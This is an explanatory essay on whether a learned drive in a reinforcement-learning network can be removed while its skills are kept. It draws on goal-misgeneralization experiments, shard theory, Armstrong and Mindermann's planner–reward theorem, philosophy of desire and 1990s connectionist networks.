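# Whether a learned drive can be separated from the skills it uses in a neural network

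## Learned drives, skills and what it means to remove one

A neural network that learns from reward can acquire a drive, which is a tendency to bring about or approach a particular kind of thing. To act on the drive, the network uses skills such as recognising the thing, predicting the effects of its own actions and finding a route. People who worry about what AI systems might come to pursue often want to remove a drive and keep the skills. They disagree about whether a network contains anything that could be removed this way.

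In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to move a simulated mouse through randomly generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese. The trained mouse heads for the cheese in many mazes, but in others it goes to the top-right corner, where the cheese was during training. If someone claimed to have removed the mouse's drive to reach cheese, its failure to reach the cheese would be weak evidence, because it may have lost the ability to tell cheese from floor or to get round walls. It may even have acquired an aversion to cheese, which is also a drive. After a successful removal, the mouse could still recognise cheese and navigate to other things, but it would walk past the cheese as it walks past a blank square.

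### How reward changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The mouse's network takes in the pixels of a picture of the maze. Each layer of units computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The multipliers in those sums are the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The units' values for a particular picture are the activations, which change with every step the mouse takes. According to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the maze network has about 3.5 million parameters (its weights and a few similar constants) in 15 convolutional layers.

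The network's last layer outputs a score for each possible action. A policy is a rule that takes an observation and returns a probability for each action. OpenAI's tutorial *Intro to Policy Optimization* builds one in a few lines of code, in which the program turns the network's scores into probabilities and the agent draws its next action at random according to them. The design doesn't assign separate parts of the network to what the agent seeks and how it gets there.

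Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that produced the mouse, does not add such labels. Its idea, as Spinning Up's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* puts it, is to push up the probabilities of actions that lead to higher return (the total reward collected) and push down the others. In its simplest form the update after an action is

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for all the weights, s for what the agent observed and a for the action it took. A measures how much better things went than expected, and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇ has one entry per weight, giving how much the log-probability of the action would change if that weight alone moved slightly. When A is positive, every weight with a non-zero entry shifts in the direction that makes the same action more likely in the same situation. A weight that helps detect yellow pixels and a weight that helps turn "cheese,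 up and to the left" into "go up" change at the same time and by the same rule. In effect, training strengthens whatever computation led up to the reward, whether or not it was relevant. When the cheese is always in the corner, a computation that moves the mouse towards the corner precedes reward as reliably as one that moves it towards cheese.

"All the weights at once" needs a qualification for large language models, which have already learned a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares ten such models before and after reinforcement learning, under seven training algorithms, and finds that only 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters effectively change. This subset is a poor candidate for the location of one particular drive, because the changed parameters are scattered through nearly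 all of the weight matrices, and runs with different training data change sets that overlap more than chance would produce.

### What a shard is

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a theory of values on this picture of training in a 2022 essay. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, where Turner was then a postdoc, summarises their view that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", called shards, that reinforcement events create. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre activates, and the thoughts that led to this ("tell a joke", "decide to hang out") grow stronger and generalise. The resulting influence is active only in similar situations. Udell and Noosphere89's wiki entry on the theory extends the definition to artificial networks and describes shards as computations that steer behaviour, rather than as influences.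 This difference has some bearing on deletion, because one can look for a computation in a network, while an influence may be only a pattern in what the whole network does.

Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans. In their example, a child's juice shard favours plans that lead to juice, and the child's world model (the part of an agent's computation that represents its surroundings and predicts how they change) determines which plans those are. A reader asked, roughly, in the comments under the essay whether each shard has its own world model. Turner, who had not wanted readers to imagine a crowd of homunculi, replied that he did not expect even the most advanced shards to have private world models that they could consult in relative isolation from the rest. He called this a guess and said that he had little evidence about how advanced shards work.

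Another reader doubted Turner's guess that shards share a world model. A person in a bad mood remembers bad things more easily, so different states seem to draw on different knowledge. The memory that licking the juice tasted sweet is also both a miniature world model and at least part of the juice shard. If that is right, deleting the shard also deletes some knowledge about juice. Turner's guess makes deletion look more feasible, because a world model that many shards share could survive the loss of any one of them. But a change to the shared part would affect every shard that relies on it. The definition of a shard also does not settle whether the detector that activates a shard is part of it, and the two main accounts of a drive disagree on this.

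### Ablation, steering and retraining

There are three usual ways to get rid of a behaviour, and each can succeed without removing a drive.

Ablation sets chosen units, weights or directions in the network to zero, or to an uninformative value such as their average, and the experimenter then checks what the network can no longer do. But a drive has many preconditions, and removing one can stop the behaviour without removing the drive. Ablating the units that detect yellow will stop the mouse from going to the cheese, because it can no longer recognise the cheese by its colour. Ablation can also make the behaviour fail for reasons unrelated to what the missing units computed, by giving later layers combinations of values that never occurred in training.

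Steering adds or subtracts a vector from the activations while the network runs, without changing the weights. Mini and colleagues made such vectors for the maze network by combining activations from different runs. Steering takes little compute, but its reversibility limits it as a way to delete a behaviour. The original behaviour returns once the experimenter stops applying the vector, because the weights that produced it are still there.

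Retraining changes the weights themselves with new examples or new rewards. One could penalise the mouse for touching cheese until it stopped. The penalty might weaken the old computation or build a second one that opposes it, and the mouse's path through the maze could look the same either way. Retraining also causes collateral damage, the loss of abilities one meant to keep. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, attribute much of this damage to entanglement, the degree to which different abilities share representations or weights. They took networks that computed a symmetric function of a number x, retrained them only on values of x from zero upwards, and then measured the error on negative values. The error rose more in ordinary trained networks than in networks built by hand to represent the symmetry once, for both sides. Retraining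 also broke the hand-built networks when the new target was too far from the old one.

### Three senses of "separable"

People who argue over whether a drive is separable from its skills often conflate three claims of very different strength. A drive is separable in description if we can describe the agent's behaviour as a drive combined with a skill. It is separable by edit if some change to the network stops the agent from pursuing the drive's goal but leaves its skills intact. It is separable by location if the drive occupies its own set of weights.

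A drive is easy to describe as separate from the skills it uses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns π no matter what reward function it receives.

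The effect of deleting the drive depends on which description of the mouse is used. If the constant planner is paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere, the drive is already empty, so deleting it changes nothing and the mouse still finds cheese. The same behaviour results if the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward and the reward function assigns 1 to each move the mouse actually makes and 0 to every other. In that description the reward function contains all the knowledge of routes, so setting it to zero makes every move tie and removes the skill along with the drive. The more natural description, in which cheese is valuable and the planner finds short paths to it, fits the mouse's behaviour no better than these two. The existence of a description is therefore no evidence about which edits the network permits.

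An example from Lehman and Stanley illustrates the gap between describing a function as separate parts and editing one of those parts in a network. The function y = k|x| is the product of k, which sets the slope, and |x|, which sets the shape. If someone builds a network by hand to compute |x| once and then multiply it by k, changing one weight changes the slope equally on both sides. Most networks that learn the same curve from examples have no such weight. They fit the left and right arms separately, so changing the slope while keeping the symmetry would require coordinated changes to many weights.

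Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found the same contrast in networks that draw pictures. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had bred one network over many generations, choosing the images they found interesting, until it drew a skull. The researchers then trained a second network by ordinary gradient descent to draw the identical skull. In the bred network, changing some single weights has a meaningful effect, such as opening the mouth, while in the trained one, changing a single weight only distorts the picture. The researchers also varied combinations of weights, in case the trained network had equally clean controls there, but the difference remained. These networks are very small, and each draws one picture and has no goals, but they show that two networks can compute the same function without allowing the same edit.

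An edit spares a skill only if the network keeps the skill it already had, rather than receiving a replacement from outside. Without this limit, separability by edit would be as trivial as separability in description, because an engineer could overwrite every weight in the mouse with those of another mouse that has the same skills and no interest in cheese. Training can produce agents that differ in this way. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally lay at the right-hand end of the level. These agents learned to run right and ignored coins placed elsewhere. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2 per cent of levels were much better at going for it. But each agent was trained separately, and no one edited one kind into the other.

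An edit can meet that condition even if the drive has no separate location. Suppose two units together store the pull of the cheese, d, and the distance to the nearest wall, w. The first unit holds w + d and the second holds w − d. If we replace both values with their average, each unit holds w, so the pull is gone and the distance to the wall is unchanged. The edit removed a direction across the two units, although neither unit stored the pull alone and every weight leading out of them passed on both quantities. Something similar may be true of the maze network, whose goal representations Mini and colleagues call "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Retargeting an agent means making it use its existing skills to pursue a different target.

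Location is therefore the strongest of the three claims. A drive with its own weights could usually be edited as well, by setting those weights to zero, provided the rest of the network still worked without their output.

### A test for selective removal

Sternberg (1999) addressed a version of this problem in psychology. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* asks how to divide a mental process into meaningful parts and proposes counting parts as modules if they can be modified separately. Sternberg looked for one factor that influences part A but not part B, and a second that influences B but not A. Most attempts to remove a drive provide at most half of this evidence. If an edit stops a mouse from pursuing cheese but spares its navigation, a single mechanism could still serve both, with pursuit failing first when that mechanism is damaged.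 A second edit that impaired navigation but left the mouse still turning towards cheese whenever it had the choice would make that explanation much less plausible.

It is hard to measure a drive separately from the skills it uses. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an attempt with agents in small mazes containing two objects. The study measures preference by which object the agent goes to, and capability by the average length of an episode, which ends when the agent reaches either object. Episodes last about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. Episode length works well as a measure of capability as long as the agent goes to something. But if an agent's only drive were successfully deleted, it might wander for 96 steps even though it could still navigate perfectly, and episode length would not distinguish it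 from an agent that had lost the ability to navigate.

Once the agent has stopped pursuing the object, a test of selective removal should check whether it can still recognise the object and whether it can still use the same skill for another goal. To test recognition, the experimenter can give the agent a task in which cheese matters without being the target, for instance as a landmark, or check whether its activations still differ when cheese is present. The second method is weaker, since a network may carry information that it no longer uses. Testing the skill requires another goal. The maze mouse already has one, which is to reach the top-right corner. If an agent has only one drive, the experimenter must supply a new target by steering or a little retraining. A retrained agent should learn to reach the new target much faster than an untrained network does, because otherwise the agent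 may have learned the skill again during retraining.

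## Two accounts of a drive, and why behaviour cannot decide between them

The component account treats a drive as a distinct part of the network that passes instructions to skills that other drives also use. On the constitutive account, a drive consists partly of the skills of recognising and pursuing its target. It then has no separate part of its own, and there may be no operation that deletes the drive but keeps the skills. Giving an agent a new target to test whether its skills have survived assumes that those skills can accept new targets, as they can on the component account.

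### The component account

The best argument for the component account is that sharing skills is efficient. Suppose an agent seeks ten kinds of object, finding a route takes 1,000 weights, and specifying which object to go to takes 20. Ten self-contained drives, each with its own route-finder, would need 10,200 weights, while ten drives that only specify the object and share one route-finder would need 1,200. Ordinary gradient descent does not penalize the use of more weights, so this saving alone would not make a network share. Faster learning is a better reason to expect sharing, because a shared route-finder can improve in every episode, whichever object the agent is seeking, while a separate one improves only when its own drive is active.

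On this picture the agent computes

action = f(surroundings, target)

where f does the perceiving and planning and the target is a short list of numbers. The drive is whatever fills the second slot. Emptying the slot removes the pursuit and leaves f as it was, and writing something else there retargets the agent.

The argument is weaker for an agent with one goal. Langosco and colleagues' mouse earned reward only for reaching cheese, so a route-finder that accepted other targets would have given it no advantage. The argument also assumes that the agent works out its routes from a target, but an agent might instead have learned which way to turn in each kind of situation.

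### The constitutive account

The constitutive account is based on the fact that policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computation preceded the reward. Reward depends on the whole sequence of seeing and approaching, and the update does not require a detachable "wanting" part. A network that goes straight from "cheese, up and to the left" to "go up" gets as much reward as one that first retrieves a stored goal.

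This argument shows only that training doesn't have to produce a separate part, so it still might. Image classifiers learn curve detectors without being trained specifically to do so, because curves help to identify many objects. A goal slot could arise for the same reason in an agent that pursues many things. The two accounts may therefore be true of different networks, or of different drives in the same network.

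Beren Millidge (2022), in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, connects the constitutive picture to the distinction between direct and amortised inference. An agent that uses direct inference works out a good action afresh each time, for instance by searching through plans. An amortised agent applies a learned mapping from situations to actions. Millidge takes shards, the contextual influences on decisions that shard theory posits, to be cached behaviours of the amortised kind. A cached behaviour has no obvious place for a different target, because it involves no search that could use one.

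A commenter on the essay suggested that shards may work in both ways. A child's lollipop shard might directly trigger licking when a lollipop is in view, and at other times bid for control of a planning module shared by several shards. Deleting the bid would leave the planner intact, but deleting the reflex would also remove the licking.

### Separable shards or one circuit

Millidge reads shard theory as the empirical claim that training a network tends to build loosely coupled subnetworks, each of which implements a behaviour that earned reward in the past. Each subnetwork becomes more active the more the current situation resembles those in which it earned reward. The subnetworks then compete through a function such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to one.

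Millidge contrasts this with a "one-big-circuit" view, in which the circuits are too tightly coupled to divide meaningfully into shards. Each reward event then modifies every part of the network, which slightly changes the probabilities of all the options. He thinks this view may be correct. He also describes an intermediate design in which the network first settles on an abstract action, such as eating the lollipop, and then translates it into muscle movements. In that design, the competition might be between interpretations of the scene.

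If the one-big-circuit view is right, deleting a drive is unlikely to work. But even if shards are separable, the component account could still be wrong. A subnetwork that implements all of cheese-seeking might contain its own cheese detector and its own way of steering. Removing it would spare the agent's other drives but destroy the skills that cheese-seeking used. Millidge's contrast is mostly about whether drives can be separated from one another, rather than from the skills they use.

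Millidge's evidence in 2022 was mixed. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later features depend on large numbers of earlier ones. Curve detectors feed fur detectors, for example, which feed dog detectors. This looks more like one big circuit. In transformers, the kind of network behind language models, researchers had found more self-contained circuits, including one that continues a repeated pattern, but Millidge warned that they understood transformers much less well than InceptionV1. Neither kind of network had learned from reward, and he knew of almost no studies of the internals of reasonably large networks trained that way.

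### Wanting as a disposition

The constitutive account resembles the action-based theory of desire in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls this the most widely held theory of desire and gives its simplest form: for an organism to desire p is for it to be disposed to act so as to bring about p. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* starts from nearly the same formula. A disposition need not show itself at every moment, so someone who is out of mangoes and unwilling to go shopping can still desire a mango, because she would get one if it were more convenient.

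The simple form counts too much as desire. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in ways that make her stutter, but she does not want to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version on which an organism that desires p is disposed to take whatever actions it *believes* are likely to bring about p. This version also has counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one from Dennis Stampe, in which a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and his nerves then make him serve that way even though he does not want to double-fault.

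The two versions have different implications for a mouse that has lost its yellow detectors. It no longer tends to reach cheese, so on the simple version its desire has gone. On the belief-involving version the desire may remain, because the mouse might still take any action it believed would lead to cheese, and lacks only beliefs about where the cheese is. But this requires the mouse to have beliefs about the effects of its actions that are distinct from its tendency to act. If its network maps pictures straight to moves, it may have no such beliefs. In that case, either the mouse never had a desire according to the second version, or the second version is no different from the first.

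The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends dispositionalism about attitudes in general. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, he calls it misleading to describe desiring something as having a representation of it stored in a "Desire Box", a common metaphor for the opposing view. The component account of a drive is close to the claim that networks have desire boxes. Schwitzgebel's reasons for doubt do not carry over directly, though, because a theory of what it takes to have a desire can leave open what produces the disposition. A learned drive could be like a thermostat's disposition to bring a room to 20 degrees, which depends on a dial that anyone can turn without damaging the boiler. Or it could be like sugar's disposition to dissolve in water, which nobody can remove while leaving the rest of the sugar as it was.

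In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), a blog post about belief, Schwitzgebel writes that he would abandon dispositionalism if someone found the stored representation. Until then, he prefers not to rely on any particular story about architecture. He imagines aliens whose behaviour and experience are virtually identical to ours but whose minds have a very different architecture. He suggests that philosophers want an account of belief because they care about predicting and explaining behaviour and experience. For that purpose, they can leave the architecture open, but someone who wants to delete a drive needs to know which architecture the agent has.

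Holistic theories hold that having a desire means having enough of the features that usually go with one, but they divide on a similar point. Functionalists take a desire to be an internal state that plays enough of the right causal roles, so a surgeon could at least look for it. Interpretationists take it to be a state of the whole organism, which exists because its behaviour makes it reasonable to interpret the organism as having the desire. Such a desire can disappear when the behaviour changes, but it need not correspond to any one part of the organism.

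### A detector with one reader, and with two

A very small network shows how a drive can have no specific location even when every weight is known. The numbers are invented. One unit, a ReLU, detects cheese in the square to the mouse's left. A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. This one outputs 2 when cheese is there. A single readout weight of 3 multiplies this output to give an approach score of 2 × 3 = 6, and the mouse moves left when the score is high.

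It is tempting to say that the detector recognises cheese and that the readout weight of 3 is how much the mouse values it. But for any positive number c, a ReLU satisfies

ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z)

so multiplying all the detector's incoming weights (and its constant term, if it has one) by c multiplies its output by c. Triple them, and the detector outputs 6 when cheese is present. Set the readout weight to 1, and the approach score is again 6. The two networks give the same score for every possible picture, including pictures in which the cheese is faint or absent. In the first, the supposed valuing factor is 3. In the second it is 1, and the other factor of 3 has moved into the detector. The behaviour fixes only the product.

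The mouse's approach is still easy to stop in both networks, either by setting the readout weight to zero or by setting the detector's incoming weights to zero. But these two edits have exactly the same effect on everything the mouse does. The first sounds like removing a desire and the second like removing an ability to recognise cheese, yet later parts of the network receive the same input after either edit. After the first edit, the detector still responds to cheese. An experimenter with access to the activations can see this response, but it no longer affects the mouse's behaviour.

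The detector can also feed a second output, which indicates where the cheese is. This output has a readout weight of 2, so its score is 4 when the cheese is to the left. In the rescaled network, where the detector outputs 6, the weight must be 2/3 to give the same score. The possible edits then have the following effects in both versions of the network.

| Edit | Approach score | Report score |
|---|---|---|
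| None | 6 | 4 |
| Set the approach readout to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Set the detector's incoming weights to zero | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the approach readout is now well defined. The mouse stops going to the cheese but can still report where the cheese is. Rescaling the detector still changes both readout weights, so the absolute size of the valuing factor remains arbitrary, but the ratio of the weights stays at 3 to 2. A defender of the constitutive account could say that the detector was also part of the drive, and that the cut destroyed the drive by removing another part. Both sides would make the same cut, and would disagree only about whether to call the detector part of the drive.

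The second reader must also take its input from the detector. If it used the approach score instead, cutting the approach readout would remove the report as well. Approach can be removed on its own because the network branches after recognition and only one branch leads to approach. This is a reason to expect separable drives in agents that use what they recognise for several purposes, and it suggests that drives may be hardest to separate in an agent trained on a single task.

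### Planners and rewards that fit the same behaviour

In the one-reader network, the behaviour determined a product but not its individual factors. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general theorem of this kind, about planners and rewards, in a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. They study how to infer human preferences from behaviour, but the steps they prove apply to any agent that fits their simple setting, including an idealised mouse.

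They assume the observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy π, which is the action the agent would take in every possible state. Watching the agent for longer, or in new surroundings, would therefore add no information. The observer must split π into a planner p and a reward function R.

Three decompositions into a planner and a reward fit any behaviour. Two of them are the odd descriptions of the mouse given earlier. The reward-free decomposition has a constant planner and a reward of zero, while the rational one rewards whatever the agent does and has a planner that picks the highest score. The third, the anti-rational decomposition, reverses both signs of the rational one, so the agent's own actions score −1 and the planner picks the lowest score. If the mouse steps left towards the cheese, the rational decomposition explains the step as picking the highest score and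 the anti-rational one explains it as picking the lowest, while reward plays no part in the reward-free explanation.

The sign reversal works for any decomposition, including the sensible one in which the mouse likes cheese and finds short routes. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and a mouse that hates cheese and plans perversely behaves exactly like a mouse that likes cheese and plans well.

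Deleting the reward by setting it to zero has the same effect under both descriptions, because (−p)(0) = p(0). If the reward is instead replaced with a new one, R′, the sensible planner produces p(R′) and the perverse one produces p(−R′), so the first mouse would seek the new target and the second would avoid it. Retargeting can therefore distinguish between the two descriptions when deletion cannot, provided that the network contains something that acts as R and that an experimenter can overwrite.

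### Why simplicity does not select the intended decomposition

A natural reply is that the perverse and empty descriptions are silly, and that Occam's razor should remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Write K for this length. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can obtain the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short instruction. So for every decomposition that fits,

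K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

In the other direction, anyone who has the policy can build the reward-free decomposition by adding a few symbols: a reward of zero and a wrapper that ignores its input. Hence

K(reward-free pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, these mean the reward-free pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The same reasoning applies to the rational and anti-rational pairs. Reversing two signs also takes only a few symbols, so any sensible pair has a counterpart with the opposite reward and nearly the same complexity. The constants depend on the programming language. A language could use a single symbol for the intended pair, so the result holds for languages that express these basic operations briefly.

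Excluding the three degenerate pairs by hand does not help much, because using the reward-free description in some states and the rational description in the rest gives a new pair that was not excluded. Counting running time as well as program length also fails, because the reward-free planner never uses its reward and so takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

The argument so far shows that the intended decomposition is no simpler than some absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, it is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description of a person has to specify how large each such bias is. The essay *Preferences and biases, the information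 argument* similarly concludes that the policy alone cannot supply a person's biases and preferences, because together they contain more information than the full policy does.

One critic has raised a serious objection to the conjecture. A description can contain more information than the policy and still be the shortest way to generate it. If a person's behaviour comes from a planner applied to a reward, the shortest program for that behaviour might run the same planner on the same reward. The critic adds that the conjecture's argument would also count against physics, because a theory with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event also fits the history of the universe. The objection weakens the claim that the intended pair is more complex than its rivals, but it does not rule out the mirror image, which is not meaningfully more complex than the original. For a maze mouse,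 which has few biases to describe, the sensible decomposition may well be among the shortest, but an observer would still need a further assumption to prefer it.

### Changing the environment

Experiments on an agent's surroundings can reveal a lot when part of the decomposition is already known. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable decides which one works. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and looks for the α at which the agent switches treatments. If the agent chooses optimally and the experimenter knows what it values, the switching point gives information about how effective the agent believes each treatment is.

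Suppose the agent believes that treatment A works only when the variable is 1, and then with probability a, and that treatment B works only when the variable is 0, and then with probability b. An agent that values all cures equally is indifferent when αa = (1 − α)b. If it switches at α = 1/4, then a = 3b, so it thinks A is three times as likely to work when the variable is 1 as B is when the variable is 0. If the experimenter does not know what the agent values, let u and v be the values the agent places on a cure by A and a cure by B. The same switching point now gives only au = 3bv. The agent may think A is three times as effective, or it may think the treatments are equally effective and care three times as much about the patients whom A cures. Repeating the test at every value of α does not help, because the switching point stays the same. As with the detector and its readout weight,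 the choices fix only a product, here of a/b, which belongs to the world model, and u/v, which belongs to the drive.

### Inspecting the internals

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what can be inferred from behaviour, but we can also inspect the inside of a neural network. They consider this possibility in an appendix about a poker game. Alice has three kings and two tens, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. She may want to win his money, or she may want to please him by letting him win. These two rewards are exact opposites here, and she calls the bet. Two algorithms could produce that call. In one, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read her algorithm would know what she wanted, which the call alone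 does not show.

That inference works only if the variable named "P_win" really is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning, and the units of a trained network have no such names. Armstrong illustrated this problem in a talk with an agent whose design is fully known. Observations affect both the agent's knowledge and its preferences, which together determine its action. He then erased the labels. The boxes for knowledge and preferences occupy equivalent positions in the diagram, so one can swap their names without changing anything. One can also redraw the boundaries so that "knowledge" covers nearly the whole agent and "preferences" only a small part.

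Daniel Filan, an audience member, objected that by a preference people mean more than just anything in the head that affects decisions. For example, someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it over others. Armstrong agreed that a fuller definition was needed, and said that each assumption about structure rules out many labellings but that the assumptions in his diagram ruled out far too few.

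Reading a network's weights therefore does not avoid the result by itself. The valuing factor in the one-reader network has no fixed place even when all the weights are known. Editing gives more information. An experimenter who cuts the approach readout in the two-reader network learns that report can survive without approach, whatever the parts are called. Two networks with the same policy can respond differently to such cuts, so the experiment can reveal a difference that observing their behaviour could not. Calling the surviving report "recognition" and the lost approach "the drive" still requires an assumption, though most people would accept those names for a mouse that can report where the cheese is but no longer goes there.

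Editing the network can also distinguish the two accounts. If a drive is a pointer into shared skills, some edit should stop the agent from pursuing an object while leaving it able to report that object, and writing a different target in the same place should make the agent pursue the new target by routes as good as before. If the drive is a fused response to what the agent sees, edits that weaken the pursuit should also damage the recognition or steering it uses. Failing to find the first kind of edit would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the experimenter may have looked in the wrong place.

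## Two small networks from the 1990s: stored beliefs and damaged reading

In the 1990s, philosophers were already arguing over whether a belief corresponds to a particular part of a neural network, and psychologists were asking the same about abilities such as reading. The philosophers focused mostly on how a network stores what it has learned, while the psychologists damaged networks to see which abilities they lost. Both groups used networks with at most a few hundred units.

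### A network with sixteen beliefs

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that everyday psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour and other beliefs and desires. A person can therefore gain or lose one at a time, and one can be active while another is idle. For example, someone might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Deleting a drive from a network while keeping the skills it uses would be a similar change.

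Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). The network had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. Each proposition was a string of 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then held all 16 answers in 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to a unit's input.

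Many of the network's weights contribute to each answer, and each weight helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether this belief played a role in a particular answer. Older models of memory gave each proposition its own labelled node, so a modeller could erase one without changing the others.

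They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable set of differences corresponded to the extra belief. This comparison is weaker evidence than the point about shared weights, because two networks trained from different random starting weights can differ everywhere even if they learn the same list. It therefore does not show the smallest change that would make Network A classify "Fish have eggs" as true without changing its other answers.

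Network A also accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set, and this is a better reason to doubt that one belief could be removed alone. The code for "Cats have legs" is exactly the code for "Cats have fur" plus the code for "Dogs have legs" minus the code for "Dogs have fur", digit by digit. The network probably answered correctly because of what it had learned about these and similar propositions, so an edit that removed "Dogs have legs" might well remove "Cats have legs" too.

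### Shared storage and separate action

Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. They also conceded that a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the addresses can erase that sentence alone. They thought critics had to show that the network was likely to contain such a code.

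Some critics suggested that a belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of hidden activity when it receives the proposition, since dispositions last, as beliefs do. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the dispositions behind different patterns are functionally inseparable, so one cannot act while another is idle. On the constitutive account, a drive and its skills are inseparable in a similar way.

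Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in 1994 that states stored in the same connections can still have discrete causal roles. They offered a model in which, they argued, distributed representations have such roles. Ramsey answered that no feature of their model was really both distributed and causally discrete.

An invented example, simpler than their model, shows what is at issue. An output unit has two inputs and stores two memories. The cue for memory P is the input (1, 1), and the cue for memory Q is (1, −1). The weights are the sum of three parts P and one part Q:

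(4, 2) = 3 · (1, 1) + 1 · (1, −1)

The cue for P produces 4 + 2 = 6, and the cue for Q produces 4 − 2 = 2. Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither weight belongs to only one memory. But Q contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the response to P's cue, so it has no effect when P is recalled. Changing the weights to (3, 3) erases Q, whose cue now produces 0, while P's cue still produces 6. Ramsey could say that only a direction in the space of weights is discrete here, and that this direction is not distributed. Even so, deleting Q only requires that such an edit exist.

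The edit works this cleanly because the two cues are at right angles and the unit just adds its inputs. Network A meets neither condition, since its codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" have six of their eight ones in the same positions, and its hidden units are non-linear. A clean edit might still exist for Network A, but the example doesn't show that one does.

Ramsey and colleagues say their argument extends to desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at the office. We ordinarily assume that one desire may have taken her there while the other played no part. The maze mouse tends to go both to the cheese and to the top-right corner, so when the cheese is in that corner, we can likewise ask which drive took it there. If the two drives are stored like P and Q, an experimenter could erase one and run the maze again. The mouse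 might make the same move with either drive alone, just as Alice might have gone to the office for either reason alone, so the experimenter should also compare the scores the network gives each move before and after the erasure.

### Double dissociations

Psychologists who study brain damage have long inferred the parts of the mind from the abilities that patients lose. A patient who is much better at one task than at another shows a single dissociation. Two patients with opposite single dissociations form a double dissociation.

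Sternberg's test for separately modifiable parts has a similar crossed form for the same reason. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but run badly, because running demands more of the same knee. A double dissociation, in which two patients show opposite impairments, seems to rule out this kind of explanation, since neither task can be the more demanding one for both patients.

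In one example from reading, patient CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while patient PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reports these scores and warns that damage to a single resource can produce a similar pattern. If reading of abstract words declines steadily as damage increases, while reading of concrete words stays high and then collapses, a mildly damaged patient might score 60 per cent on abstract words and 90 on concrete ones, and a severely damaged patient 30 and 10. These two patients would have opposite preferences, but the mildly damaged one would do better on both kinds of word. CAV and PW each did better than the other on one kind, so this explanation does not fit them.

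### Plaut's damaged reading network

David Plaut produced a double dissociation of this kind by damaging a network that he describes as having no separable components (*Double dissociation without modularity*, 1995). The network came from *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), a study of a reading disorder in which patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean".

The version used to study concreteness learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten hidden units between them. Sets of ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning and sound layers. These signals pulled a roughly correct pattern towards the exact pattern of a known word. Concrete words had more active meaning features than abstract words.

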